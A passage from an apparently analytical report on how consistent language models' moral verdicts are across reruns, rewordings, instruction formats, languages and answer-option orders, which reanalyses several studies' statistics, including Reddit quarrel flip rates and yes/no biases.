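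Disagreements between Luna's answers to the same prompt look like random variation rather than the effect of an update. Its answers agreed in 82.5% of pairs about 3 days apart and in 85.7% of pairs about 14 days apart, but only 126 pairs had the shorter gap, so the difference means little. On a scale from −1 to 1 for how far a model's answers favour breaking a moral rule for the greater good, Luna's average moved by less than 0.001 between the two rounds. An update that made its answers favour rule-breaking more would have shifted that average, whereas random changes in both directions cancel out.

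These percentages exclude pairs in which at least one answer contained no readable verdict, between a fifth and a quarter of all pairs for each model. The models also answered without reasoning first, and Van Nuenen and Sachdeva likewise asked for the verdict before the explanation. A model that reasons first makes many more random draws before it reaches a verdict, so its self-agreement could be quite different.

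Ratings vary more between runs than verdicts do. In *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026) described two patients who need the same kidney, one of whom has smoked, drunk heavily, taken drugs or eaten badly. They asked 12 models, in 19 configurations, to rate how responsible this patient was for the behaviour, the illness and missing the transplant. They ran every version of the scenario ten times in each configuration at temperature 1. For each question, they calculated the share of runs that gave a model's most common rating. The median share across configurations ranged from 63% to 84%, depending on the question.

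If a model gives its most common rating in 84% of runs and a neighbouring rating in the rest, two runs match only 73% of the time. Hosseini and colleagues compare their figures with chance levels of 20% on a five-point scale and 14% on a seven-point scale. These levels are too low, because the figures count whichever rating comes up most often. In ten random picks from five ratings, the most common one takes about 38% on average. The observed shares are still far above that. Some of the variation is also not strictly occasion noise, because each model's earlier answers stayed in the prompt for the rest of the session. Once two sessions had produced different answers, their later prompts were no longer identical.

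### Judging tasks outside morality

The available comparisons do not support the idea that models' moral verdicts are much less steady than their other judgments. In the same study, Huang had two models read free-text answers to the dilemmas and record which course of action each answer had chosen. Over three runs, the models gave the same reading every time for 99.8% and 99.3% of the texts, respectively, but the right answer in this task is usually plain.

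The audit by Zhu and Zhang gave much worse results. They had planned to use a language model as a measuring instrument in research on mathematical reasoning, and before collecting data they preregistered the standards it had to meet. In the first test, the model read four solutions to an arithmetic problem, complete or cut short, and estimated the probability that each was correct. Zhu and Zhang ranked the solutions by these estimates, repeated the requests at temperature zero, and compared the two rankings by their *rank correlation*, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. They required a median of 0.90 and got 0.40. With four solutions, moving the third-ranked solution to first gives a correlation of 0.40.

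The model's probability estimates for the solutions typically moved by only less than 0.01 between runs. But in about 84% of the problems the four solutions were all correct or all wrong, so correctness gave no basis for ranking them. The closest two estimates typically differed by less than a billionth, so even a tiny change was enough to reorder them. Although the whole audit involved almost 53,000 requests, the figure of 0.40 comes from only 31 groups of four solutions. It shows how unstable a forced ranking of near-equals can be, and doesn't measure the general reliability of language models as judges.

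In the second test, Zhu and Zhang sent the model 100 requests to rank ten solutions, then sent the same requests again the next day. Only 78 of the complete rankings were unchanged, while the test required 99. However, the top choice was the same in 95, and 98.6% of all pairs of solutions kept their order. When Zhu and Zhang repeated the test with models from four providers, median agreement on the complete ranking within a day ranged from 74% for Mistral's to 88% for DeepSeek's.

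They also built sets of ten solutions, one correct and nine with a deliberate error. In four passes a few minutes apart, the model's preference between the correct solution and a faulty one varied for only 19 of 765 pairs, or 2.5%. These repeats were much closer together in time than the others, so the comparison is rough, but it fits the other results. Models are almost perfectly consistent when one answer is clearly better and much less consistent when the options are close. Agreement on the two-option moral verdicts was between 86% and 99%, as one would expect from a mixture of clear and close cases, so these results don't suggest that moral subject matter in itself makes models erratic.

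### What high self-agreement can hide

A verdict of "not at fault" covers everything from admirable conduct to conduct that only just escapes blame, so a model's assessment can vary widely between runs without changing its verdict. Huang also had the models rate the acceptability of each course of action, on scales from 0 to 10 and from 0 to 100. Only 40% of the repeated rating prompts produced the same number every time, with a range of 9.5% to 78.5% across individual configurations. Hosseini and colleagues used two scales to ask whether a patient was responsible for the harmful behaviour. The median share of the most common answer was 84% on the five-point scale and 63% on the seven-point scale, though the scenarios also differed somewhat.

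Fine rating scales can make a model look less consistent than it is, because a change from 71 to 72 counts as a disagreement. On these scales, the standard deviation of the ratings is more informative than the share of exact matches. A model whose ratings stay within a point of each other is steady for most purposes, even if they rarely match.

High self-agreement may also have little to do with the dilemma, since a model that always answers "no" will agree with itself on every run. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the steadiest of the three models in Huang's repeat test, had the largest yes/no bias in the study when its reasoning was off. It tended to answer "no" both when asked whether it approved of an action and when asked whether it opposed the same action.

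An average over many cases also doesn't show which ones are unstable. Luna gave the same answer in 85.6% of pairs. It would get this figure if it split about 92 to 8 between two answers on every prompt, or if it always gave the same answer on 71% of the prompts and chose between two answers with equal probability on the other 29%. In the first scenario, a person who asks once will nearly always get the model's usual answer. In the second, someone with a clear case can rely on getting it, but someone with a close case gets a random verdict without warning.

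Real models are probably nearer to the second version. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that the runs split mainly on cases open to several plausible judgments, so the average depends heavily on the mix of cases. In their set, 55.6% of the original verdicts blamed the other person, and this was also the verdict that changed least often when they altered the posts. A set with more evenly balanced quarrels would probably have given lower self-agreement for the same four models. GPT-4.1's 96.1% is compatible with a coin toss between two verdicts on about one case in twenty, and DeepSeek's 86.6% with a coin toss on more than one in six. The woman who quarrelled with her sister can find out whether her case is one of these only by asking about it several times.

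## Rewording the case or rearranging the instructions

Suppose the woman who quarrelled with her sister asks a model about it ten times in the same words and gets the same verdict every time. She has tested only one description of the quarrel. On another day she might have worded the same facts differently, and the model might have given a different verdict.

How a noise audit should classify variation from wording depends on how people choose their words. Suppose a model blames the person in a case in 90% of runs under one wording and 10% under another. Within either wording, the variance of a single verdict is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. If people choose between the wordings arbitrarily, using each half the time, the model assigns blame in half of all runs and the variance rises to 0.25. The additional 0.16 works like occasion noise, because the same model's verdicts on the same case vary for no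 good reason. An audit that reruns only one wording doesn't measure this additional variance.

People do not choose their words at random, though. Some habitually defend themselves and others apologise. If self-defence always pushes a model towards blame, a defensive writer gets a harsher verdict every time, and rerunning the prompt will not reveal this stable bias against one phrasing. A researcher can measure the gap between the verdicts on two phrasings without knowing the correct verdict. If the facts are the same and the verdicts conflict, at least one is wrong, but the gap does not show which phrasing gets the better verdict.

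### Eleven edits to each Reddit post

The fullest evidence comes from the Reddit posts used in the repeat runs above. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva had a fifth model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, rewrite each of the 2,939 posts in eleven ways, and the four judge models gave 129,156 verdicts on the rewrites. A verdict counts as a flip if it differs from the most common of the model's three verdicts on the original post.

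| Family | Edit | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| Surface | Add an irrelevant sentence, such as one about the weather | 8.1% |
| Surface | Remove one background sentence | 7.9% |
| Surface | Change a trivial detail | 6.9% |
| Persuasion | Narrator admits having reacted this way before | 12.1% |
| Persuasion | Narrator reports that others think he was wrong | 11.6% |
| Persuasion | Narrator insists he did nothing wrong | 11.0% |
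| Persuasion | Narrator says the other person always acts like this | 10.6% |
| Persuasion | Narrator expresses guilt | 10.5% |
| Persuasion | Narrator reports that others support him | 9.1% |
| Point of view | First person, without Reddit slang | 21.3% |
| Point of view | Third person, in neutral language | 27.3% |

On average, verdicts flipped 7.5% of the time after surface edits, 10.8% after persuasion and 24.3% after a change in point of view. For 37.9% of the posts, the verdict stayed the same through the surface edits but flipped when the point of view changed.

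Van Nuenen and Sachdeva's design does not isolate narrative voice, although they conclude that models respond strongly to it. The original posts were already in the first person, so the first-person version flipped 21.3% of verdicts without changing the voice. It removed the forum's slang and ended with a question such as "Am I at fault?" The models also chose among the forum's own abbreviations for the original posts, but among plain labels such as "At_Fault" for both rewritten versions. The six-point gap between the two versions is therefore a better guide to the effect of third-person narration than the 24.3%, which combines changes to the story, the question and the possible answers.

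### Surface edits and the noise floor

Some verdicts would have flipped without any edit. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva account for this with a "noise floor" of 4% to 13%, and conclude that the 7.5% flip rate for surface edits falls largely within it. However, the floor is the share of cases on which three runs were not unanimous, which is too high a baseline for a flip rate.

Suppose a model gives one of two verdicts on a case with probability *p* and the other with probability *q* = 1 − *p*. Three runs fail to agree with probability 3*pq*. A fourth run on the unedited case differs from the majority of the first three with probability

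$$pq\,(1 + 4pq)$$

Dividing this by 3*pq* gives (1 + 4*pq*) / 3, which is close to one third when the model is nearly always consistent and two thirds when it is evenly split. On a case with a 90 to 10 split, for example, three runs disagree 27% of the time, but a fourth run differs from their majority only 12% of the time. A fair floor for the flip rate is therefore one third to two thirds of the published floor.

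| Model | Published floor | Flips expected from rerunning alone | Flips after surface edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 1.3–2.6% | 7.3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6.2% | 2.1–4.1% | 7.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 9.8% | 3.3–6.5% | 7.6% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.4% | 4.5–8.9% | 8.2% |

(The third column is this report's arithmetic. Allowing for all five verdict categories would raise its upper limits somewhat, but most split runs involve only two.)

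The flip rates of GPT-4.1 and Claude exceeded even the published floor, and Qwen's exceeded the corrected one. Only DeepSeek's flips could all be occasion noise. Surface edits therefore seem to have a small effect of their own, at least 4.7 percentage points for GPT-4.1 and perhaps none for DeepSeek. Running the unedited posts a fourth time and comparing the verdicts with the same majority would settle the question with little extra compute.

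Some of the edits may not have been trivial, either. One removed the narrator's age, height and weight from a post about body image, where they could well matter. Two people checked 100 edited posts of all kinds and agreed that every one preserved the core conflict. But one noticed unintended changes in 19 posts and the other in 8, and their rate of agreement implies that only one post was in both groups. Some of the extra flips may be reasonable responses to unintended changes.

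### Which cases flip

The flips cluster in certain posts. Each post received twelve verdicts after surface edits, three from each model. If every verdict had the same 7.5% chance of flipping, about 39% of posts would have no flips. The actual share was 59%, so the remaining posts had more flips each than a uniform rate would produce.

Repeating the prompt helps to identify posts whose verdicts are likely to flip. On the 200 posts that each model judged 15 times, van Nuenen and Sachdeva calculated the entropy of the verdicts from runs 2 to 15 and counted flips against run 1. If the two measures had shared a run, an unusual verdict in it would have raised both. The correlation between entropy and flips was 0.23 for GPT-4.1 and 0.49 for DeepSeek, with the other models in between. (The abstract gives 0.37 to 0.71.) Based on the squared correlations, run-to-run variation accounts for only 5% to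 24% of the variance in flip rate between posts.

Disagreement between runs is therefore a useful warning that edits may flip the verdict, but agreement is less reassuring. At a normalised entropy of 0.4, the fitted model predicts that the verdict will flip in 35% to 55% of edited versions. At 0.05, where the runs almost always agree, it still predicts flips in 15% to 25%.

How often a verdict flipped also depended on what it was originally. "No one at fault" flipped most often (54.0%), followed by "all at fault" (50.6%), "narrator at fault" (29.8%) and "other person at fault" (8.9%). These rates can't be averages over all the edits. "Other person at fault" made up 55.6% of the original verdicts, so the overall flip rate would have to be at least 18%, but van Nuenen and Sachdeva report 12.4%. They also give 30.2% for "no one at fault" elsewhere in the paper. The order of the categories is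 more trustworthy than the numbers. It is also plausible, since a verdict that blames everyone or no one can change if the model becomes only slightly more critical of one person.

In 58% of flips, the narrator went from blamed to cleared or the reverse. The share was 28% for GPT-4.1 and 78% for Qwen, which seldom used the intermediate verdicts.

### When a different verdict is reasonable

In one post, a man says his girlfriend gets severe anxiety from caffeine. She asked him to make her a cup of Earl Grey. He asked whether she was sure and gently tried to dissuade her, and she felt judged. He ended the post by asking whether he was wrong to question her decision. Three of the four models found no one at fault, and the fourth blamed the girlfriend.

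In one edited version, the closing question became "I don't think I did anything wrong here." This edit was meant to help the narrator, but three models switched from blaming no one to blaming him. Claude called him "paternalistic", and DeepSeek wrote that he should have respected her autonomy. Across all edits and models, the verdict on this post flipped in 26 of 44 possible cases, and 24 of those flips changed whether the models blamed him.

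The man had asked about his conduct, which was the same in both versions, and the models' explanations criticised that conduct rather than his certainty. The harsher verdict might still be defensible as a judgment of his character, because a man who is certain he was right is less open to correction than one who wonders whether he was wrong.

Other persuasion edits add real evidence. A narrator's admission that this isn't the first time is new information about him and may justify a different verdict. Reports of what friends think are also evidence, though weaker. The 10.8% flip rate for persuasion therefore includes both reasonable updating and susceptibility to rhetoric, as van Nuenen and Sachdeva acknowledge.

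A change in point of view is harder to interpret, because each verdict might be a fair response to the text the model was given. A first-person account gives only one side, so a sensible listener wonders what the sister would say, while a neutral third-person account reads like established fact. Rewriting can also change how deliberate an action seems. But the woman could have written either text. If the verdict depends on which one she writes, she learns little from it about the quarrel, even if the model read both texts sensibly.

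Deciding which changes ought to matter can require a moral theory. In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, Sauter and Schirmer (2026) altered dilemmas in ways that psychologists know influence people. In one dilemma, a gang has taken hostages, and the only way to save them is to kill the gang's leader. One version adds that the killing could prevent further crimes, another describes the hostages' terrified screams, and a third replaces the hostages with the reader's family. They put such dilemmas to 22 models, 60 times per version. Most changes made a model 5 to 15 percentage points more likely to choose the action that breaks a moral rule.

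Someone who believes that people owe more to their own families will want the third version to matter, but a strict impartialist will count the same shift as an error. The screams add little to the facts, because anyone can infer that hostages are frightened. Sauter and Schirmer surveyed 132 people on 20 of the dilemmas. Close relationships moved these people most (12.2 points) and consequences least (8.3 points), whereas most models responded most to consequences. Matching human reactions would not make the models right, and Sauter and Schirmer leave open how sensitive a model should be. They tested no irrelevant changes, so we can't tell how much of the shift any added clause would have produced.

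Rewording a prompt can also change the question. In *Incoherent by Design?*, Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026) tested whether models contradict themselves while reasoning within one ethical theory, and report contradiction rates of up to 78%. The 78% figure is seven of nine pairs of answers from three small models, all about one case, in which a dying woman with dementia keeps asking for her husband, who died five years ago, and her child says he is at the shops. These prompts all appealed to duty. One described the lie as a violation of the duty to be truthful and asked, "Is this morally correct?" Another used the same words after a sentence about telling her the truth. "This" refers to opposite actions in the two prompts, so different answers are appropriate.

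Nokhiz and colleagues also counted some pairs of answers as contradictory because their stated reasons differed. Llama's answers to these two prompts both leaned cautiously towards the comforting lie, but they were scored as contradictory because one appealed to motives and consequences and the other to a duty to weigh honesty against harm. Across all four cases, 9 of 36 pairs conflicted under the duty-based prompts and 7 of 36 under prompts about overall welfare. With so few prompts and such a broad definition of contradiction, these figures are a poor guide to how often rewording a case changes the verdict.

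### Changing the instructions

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also kept the posts fixed and varied the instructions. In the standard format, the model gave a verdict and then an explanation. A second format reversed the order. A third moved the instructions to the system message, a separate text in which developers tell a model how to behave. In the fourth, the model received only the post, without instructions or labels, and could answer in any form.

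They tested these formats on 100 unedited posts, with 400 verdicts per format. Putting the explanation first changed 22.8% of the verdicts, and moving the instructions changed 22.5%. Those two formats differed from each other on 28.0% of verdicts. Free-form answers differed from the structured verdicts 51% to 55% of the time.

Moving the instructions changed 39% of GPT-4.1's verdicts but only 11% of Claude's. With 100 posts per model, these figures could be off by up to about ten points, but the gap is too large to be sampling error. GPT-4.1 was also the most consistent of the four models when the prompt stayed the same, so a model that agrees with itself on repeated runs can still change its verdicts when the format changes. The system version of the instructions defines the labels more briefly, which may account for some of the changes, although Van Nuenen and Sachdeva call the relocated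 instructions identical.

They conclude that format affects verdicts more than anything else they tested. The comparison exaggerates the difference because the two sets of cases were not alike. For the format test, they selected equal numbers of posts from four verdict categories, based on GPT-4.1's verdicts. "Other person at fault", the most stable verdict, therefore made up a quarter of the sample instead of more than half. Across all four formats, 40.5% of these verdicts changed at least once, compared with about 80% in each of the other categories. Restoring the usual mix would lower the overall rate from about 71% to about 58%. The published noise floor is also too low for this sample, because closely balanced cases vary more between identical runs.

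The free-form figure also depends on judging which verdict a paragraph of advice amounts to, and two people who coded a sample of the answers chose the same category only about two-thirds of the time (Cohen's kappa of 0.57). The language model that coded the full set agreed with them less often, matching one person on 47.5% of the sample and the other on 55.9%. It classed 40% of the answers as giving no verdict, while the two people did so for 15% and 19%. A coder this unreliable would report many changes even if the models' verdicts had stayed the same. The sample deliberately included many ambiguous answers, so the coding of the full set was probably better than this, but the 51% to 55% still includes an unknown amount of coding error.

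The coders agreed much more often on whether an answer blamed the narrator at all (88.7%, kappa 0.76), and the model's coding was also close to theirs on this simpler question. This agreement makes the much lower rate of blame in free-form answers more informative. The models blamed the narrator alone in 38.2% of cases in the standard format and 9.2% in the free-form format, where they tended to offer support and practical advice instead. Most people who consult a model about a quarrel use something like the free-form format, so a study that requires a label may overstate how harshly models will judge them.

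### Random scatter and consistent tilts

Two versions of a prompt can be compared in the same way as two models, by counting the cases that are condemned under only one of them. Flips in opposite directions cancel out and behave like noise. The net difference is how much the new version shifts the verdicts overall. The counts below cover flips that changed whether the model blamed the narrator.

| Change | Newly blamed | Newly cleared | Net tilt, as a share of these flips |
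|---|---|---|---|
| Surface edits | 239 | 490 | 34% towards clearing |
| Edits meant to blame the narrator | 1,931 | 601 | 53% towards blame |
| Edits meant to clear the narrator | 1,404 | 938 | 20% towards blame |
| Point of view | 1,852 | 1,254 | 19% towards blame |
| Structured instruction changes | 295 | 940 | 52% towards clearing |
| Free-form answers | 100 | 775 | 77% towards clearing |

The figures for surface edits and structured instruction changes are van Nuenen and Sachdeva's totals minus the other rows. The researchers describe the surface flips as largely symmetrical, but by this subtraction, twice as many went from blaming the narrator to clearing him as the reverse. Random flips would mostly have gone towards blame, because most narrators started out cleared. That starting imbalance could explain some of the modest tilt towards blame in the third and fourth rows. It cannot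 explain the results for the instruction changes, because GPT-4.1 had originally blamed half the narrators in that sample.

The instruction changes and the edits meant to blame the narrator therefore resemble a stable bias more than occasion noise. A developer's choice of format affects how lenient the judge will be, and users can't discover this by asking again. Individual phrases can have a similar effect. The share of verdicts against the narrator rose by 4.3 points when the narrator reported that other people disapproved, and by 1.9 when the narrator insisted they were innocent.

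Text unrelated to the case can also change the verdicts. In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) put short passages, such as descriptions of a pleasant picnic or a foul smell, before moral questions. Unpleasant passages generally made models more disapproving of other people and less likely to follow moral rules themselves. In clear-cut dilemmas, they lowered the probability that Llama-3.2-3B would choose the rule-following action by more than 30 percentage points on average. Much of this drop came from adding any passage at all, since pleasant and neutral ones also lowered the probability. Compared with neutral passages, unpleasant ones lowered it by at most a little over 10 points in any model.

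The effects were smaller on 250 Reddit quarrels. After an unpleasant passage, Gemma-3-4B gave the verdict that everyone was at fault 7.1 points more often than with no passage, and 4.5 points more often than after a neutral one. Shaw and colleagues found no significant effect on these quarrels for GPT-4.1, the only large model in the study, so the small models' results may not apply to the models most people use. Where the effect exists, a person who complains about a miserable day before describing a quarrel will tend to get a harsher answer, no matter how many times she repeats the request.

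Translating a case changes its wording but should preserve its facts. In *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language*, Li, Kang and De Bie (2026) separately varied the language of the case and the language in which the model reasons, which normally change together. They used 847 Reddit dilemmas and 1,048 Chinese ones, translated each set into the other language, and had nine models judge every case in all four combinations. In their example, wealthy parents refuse to support their son's pregnant girlfriend unless she takes a paternity test. The model condemned the parents when it reasoned in English and supported them when it reasoned in Chinese, whichever language the story was in.

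On the Reddit cases, changing the language of the story shifted the share of verdicts that blamed the narrator by 3.5 percentage points on average, and changing the language of the reasoning shifted it by 7.2. The figures for the Chinese cases were almost the same. Models were generally more lenient when everything was in Chinese. However, Li and colleagues made the models reason in Chinese by telling them they were native Chinese speakers, so the models may have been playing a character as well as changing language.

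The two changes differed much less in how many individual verdicts they flipped. On the Reddit cases, changing the reasoning language flipped between 0.82 and 1.15 times as many verdicts as changing the story language, depending on the model. Changing the story language produced a smaller net shift because more of its flips cancelled out. Each model's highest flip rate on either set of cases ranged from 16% to 37%. Li and colleagues ran each combination only once, at temperature zero, so an unknown part of these rates is occasion noise.

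They also estimated how strongly each model's verdicts depended on considerations such as harm, loyalty and authority. The ranking of these considerations stayed fairly stable, with a mean rank correlation of 0.88 between the two sets of cases, but overall severity shifted with the language of the reasoning. Someone who switches from English to Chinese may therefore get verdicts that reflect similar priorities but a different threshold for blame.

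## Answer order, yes/no wording and the form of the question

The woman who quarrelled with her sister could end her account by asking "Was I wrong?" or "Was I right?" A model that tends to answer "no" would clear her if she asked the first question and blame her if she asked the second, and repeating either question would not change its verdict.

In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) found such a tendency in most of the models they tested, but not in people. They tested GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5, according to 404 Media, and newer models have since replaced all four. They asked each model either to advise someone facing a dilemma or to answer as a human participant would. The first of their four studies compared the models' answers to 22 dilemmas with those of a representative sample of 285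 Americans. Some dilemmas set self-interest against the common good, and others set the best overall outcome against a moral rule. In the dilemmas involving a moral rule, the models favoured inaction more strongly than people did.

That result was ambiguous, because answering "no" often means doing nothing. In 404 Media's example, you are on an important call when your roommate has a serious problem. If you answer "no" to "Do you leave the meeting to go and help?", you may prefer to stay, or you may just prefer saying "no". Asking whether you stay in the meeting separates these preferences, because "no" now means leaving.

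In their second study, Cheung and colleagues reworded the dilemmas along these lines and recruited 474 new participants. People's choices stayed fairly stable. Most of the models leaned towards "no" under either wording, so the rewording reversed their decisions. An earlier version of the paper, *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, names GPT-4o as the exception. The preference for inaction remained, so the preference for "no" did not account for it. According to PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, the models showed both biases again on more everyday dilemmas. Cheung and colleagues then compared versions of Llama 3.1 with and without the later training that turns a model into a chatbot, and concluded that this training was the likely source of the biases.

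### The order and labels of the options

When a prompt says "Answer yes or no", a model that answers "no" may be favouring the second option, whatever the question. Some models have had strong preferences for options in a particular position. *Diminished diversity-of-thought in a standard large language model* reports an extreme case, in which GPT-3.5 chose its own political orientation from a list. When the list ended with "strongly conservative", the model chose that answer in 99.6% of runs. When the order was reversed, it chose "strongly liberal" in 99.3% of 1,030 runs. An audit that repeated only one version would have found almost no occasion noise, even though the answer depended almost entirely on the order of the list.

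Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, showed how such habits can be mistaken for moral preferences. They repeated an experiment by Takemoto that gave language models Moral Machine scenarios, in which a self-driving car's brakes fail and the model must decide which of two groups dies by answering "Case 1" or "Case 2". Using Llama-2-7B on 50,000 scenarios, they got almost the same results as Takemoto, after discarding the fifth of the replies that did not clearly pick a case. When they renamed the options "(A)" and "(B)", the model's decisions changed, often to the opposite. Swapping "Case 1" and "Case 2" between the two outcomes also shifted its preferences noticeably.

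Takemoto's procedure also had not spread the groups evenly over the two labels. If, for example, "Case 1" spares the younger group in 60% of the scenarios, a model that always answers "Case 1" will spare the young 60% of the time and appear to value youth, even though age played no part in its answers. When Oh and Demberg generated a balanced set, some models showed no significant preference on several characteristics and seemed to choose at random. The models did much better on scenarios without a moral conflict.

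Oh and Demberg conclude that the earlier findings about models' moral preferences do not hold. Llama-2 and the other models in Takemoto's experiment are several generations old, so the size of these effects is a poor guide to newer systems. An unbalanced set of cases would still give misleading results for any model that prefers one label.

### Separating the verdict from the word and its position

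When a model answers "no", it gives a verdict, uses a particular word and picks one of two printed options. If rewording the question changes the answer, any of these could be the cause. Huang designed an experiment to separate these causes. Nineteen of the 20 dilemmas came word for word from Cheung and colleagues' materials. In each dilemma, one action breaks a moral rule for the greater good and the other keeps the rule. The ten Claude, GPT and Gemini models answered under various reasoning settings, for a total of 23 configurations and 1.35 million requests.

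The first step was to change the verb. One prompt asked "Do you APPROVE" of the rule-breaking action, and the other asked "Do you OPPOSE" it, with every other word the same. Let $p_+$ be the probability that the model supports the action when support means answering "yes", as it does in the first prompt. Let $p_-$ be the probability that it supports the action when support means answering "no", as in the second. Huang combines them in two ways:

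$$z = p_+ + p_- - 1 \qquad\qquad b = p_+ - p_-$$

The stance, *z*, runs from −1 (always keep the rule) to +1 (always break it). The effect of the question's form, *b*, is positive if it shifts the model toward "yes" and negative if it shifts the model toward "no".

Suppose a model answers "yes" to the "approve" question in 90% of runs and "no" to the "oppose" question in 50%. Its stance is 0.9 + 0.5 − 1 = 0.4, and its pull is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4. It supports the action in 70% of its answers overall. A model with the same stance and no pull would support it in 70% of its answers to each question. A model that says "no" to everything has $p_+ = 0$ and $p_- = 1$, so its stance is 0 and its pull is −1. Anyone who asked it only the "approve" question would conclude that it firmly rejects the action.

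The second step reversed the printed order in half the prompts, putting "no" first. Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning had a pull of −0.91 when "yes" came first, so it answered "yes" less than one time in twenty across the two questions. Huang's figures imply a pull of about −0.49 when "no" came first. Averaging the two pulls cancels the effect of position, so the average, −0.70, measures Sonnet's preference for the word "no". Half the difference between them, −0.21, measures its preference for the option printed last.

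This still doesn't separate the word from the verdict, because "yes" is both a word and an affirmation. For the third step, Huang had the models answer with "A" for yes and "B" for no, or the reverse. Independently changing the verb, the meaning of the letters and the printed order gives eight prompts. Over all eight, any preference for a letter or a position cancels out. A consistent model affirms in exactly half of its answers, because if it affirms that it approves, it also denies that it opposes. A model that affirms more than half the time is biased toward the affirmative verdict itself.

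### Two models that a simple test misjudges

GPT-5.6-Luna without reasoning affirmed in about 71% of its answers to the lettered prompts, a pull of +0.42 (95% interval +0.27 to +0.58) and the largest in the study. The pull was nearly as large when numerals (+0.38) or plus and minus signs (+0.39) replaced the letters.

| Model, reasoning off | Total pull, "yes" printed first | From the word | From the position | Pull towards affirming, with letters |
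|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.91 | −0.70 | −0.21 | +0.04 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.74 | −0.40 | −0.33 | +0.03 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | −0.08 | −0.03 | −0.05 | +0.42 |

A simple flipped-question test asks whether the model approves, then whether it opposes, and compares the answers. It yields only the first column of figures, where Sonnet looks like the worst model in the study and Luna one of the best. Sonnet's figure is so large because two superficial habits add together. When it answered with letters, it showed almost no preference for affirming or denying, although it chose B about 70% of the time. Luna's figure is close to zero, but its letter answers depended heavily on which verb the question used. Changing the answer words and balancing their order removes most of Sonnet's contradictions between the two verbs but not Luna's, so Luna needs a different remedy.

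A general tendency to affirm should also raise Luna's share of "yes" answers to plain yes/no questions, so it is unclear why those answers look so balanced. A bias towards the word "no" may cancel the tendency out, or the tendency may arise only when a letter or sign stands in for the answer. Huang's figures do not show which explanation is right. If the second is, the simple test is accurate for plain yes/no questions and misleads only people who apply its result to other formats.

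A follow-up experiment showed that Luna's bias depends on how the question is reversed. Instead of changing the verb, Huang rewrote the whole question, as Cheung and colleagues had, so that "yes" stood for one course of action in one version and for the other in the second. Luna's pull towards affirming shrank to between +0.07 and +0.13, too little to distinguish from zero, and a pull of −0.29 towards the word "no" appeared. The Claude models' preference for "no" persisted and grew, from −0.91 to −0.96 for Sonnet and from −0.74 to −0.94 for Haiku.

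One objection to the whole approach is that two "no" answers need not be a contradiction, because a person with no view on an action can truthfully say that she neither approves nor opposes it. The follow-up's rewritten questions leave less room for this, because someone in a meeting has to either leave or stay, though two "no" answers could still mean that neither course is right. Huang also replies that when the models stated a decision in their own words, they committed to one course in 97.5% of answers. Huang adds that if indecision produced the "no" answers, other undecided models should give them too. By their own ratings, GPT-5.4-mini was close to undecided on 17 of the 18 dilemmas and Sonnet on all 18, but GPT-5.4-mini's pull from the word was −0.03, against −0.70 for Sonnet.

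The evidence is limited, despite the 1.35 million requests. The main analysis covers only 18 dilemmas (all but the two veterinary ones), and more requests about these cannot show how a model would respond to others. All 18 are well known and may have been in the models' training data. Sonnet's yes/no figures rest on 43% of the planned sets of prompts, because many of its answers contained no readable verdict, and its figures for letters cover only 11 dilemmas. The paper is a preprint by a single author. Even so, after a correction for the number of comparisons, 20 of the 23 configurations still had at least one pull larger than 0.05. The pulls had no common direction. With yes/no answers, for example, the Gemini models favoured the first option, while the Claude models favoured the last where they had a sizeable preference.

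### Ratings scatter less than yes/no answers

Huang's models rated a rule-breaking and a rule-keeping course of action in 24 versions of the question. The versions differed in the course they named, the wording (whether the action was acceptable, whether it was right, or whether one should do it), the top of the scale (10 or 100) and the meaning of the high end (approval or disapproval). The stance is the rating of the rule-breaking course minus that of the rule-keeping course, after both are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, so it lies between −1 and +1.

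After Huang removed the variation between reruns, the stances from equivalent versions of a dilemma had a standard deviation of only 0.10 to 0.21, depending on the configuration. The pull *b* is directly comparable to these figures. In the example above, someone who asked only whether the model approves would infer a stance of 2 × 0.9 − 1 = 0.8, and someone who asked only whether it opposes would infer 0. The standard deviation of 0.8 and 0 is 0.4, the same as *b*. By this measure, Sonnet's yes/no answers varied more than four times as much as any configuration's ratings.

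Some of the scatter in the ratings may be reasonable, because the choice between "acceptable", "right" and "should" accounted for about 45% of the variation due to the form of the question, and these words differ in meaning. For example, giving away half one's income may be acceptable without being something one should do.

Part of the gap between ratings and yes/no answers comes from forcing a choice. Huang models the probability of supporting the action as

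$$p_\pm = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta \pm m)/s}}$$

Here *θ* is the stance from the ratings, *m* is the amount by which the form of the question shifts it, and *s* is how gradually the model moves from never supporting the action to always supporting it as the stance rises. If the shift is small (*m* = 0.1) and the transition is abrupt (*s* = 0.05), a model facing a balanced dilemma (*θ* = 0) supports the action 88% of the time under one form and 12% under the other, a pull of 0.76. On a dilemma where its stance is 0.5, it supports the action practically every time under both forms, so the pull is almost zero. The form of the question shifts the stance by the same amount in both dilemmas, but the model contradicts itself only when the dilemma is close to balanced.

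A small average effect can therefore mean that the wording has little influence on a model, or just that few of the dilemmas were close for it. Only three of the 18 were close for Gemini 3 Flash, and according to the fit, its near-zero average came from two larger shifts in opposite directions. But magnification cannot explain all of the gap. For the models most affected by the answer word, the fitted shift reached about 0.4 on the scale of the ratings, roughly twice the largest scatter among the ratings.

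Huang tested the formula by predicting Haiku's answers to ten new dilemmas before decoding them. The predicted pulls were −0.44 for the word and −0.37 for the position, and the observed pulls were −0.49 and −0.32. The predictions for individual dilemmas were poor, with correlations of 0.20 and 0.39. For the position, reusing the average from the original dilemmas would have worked better. The formula therefore gives a fair idea of how much a set of dilemmas will be affected, but it doesn't reliably identify which ones.

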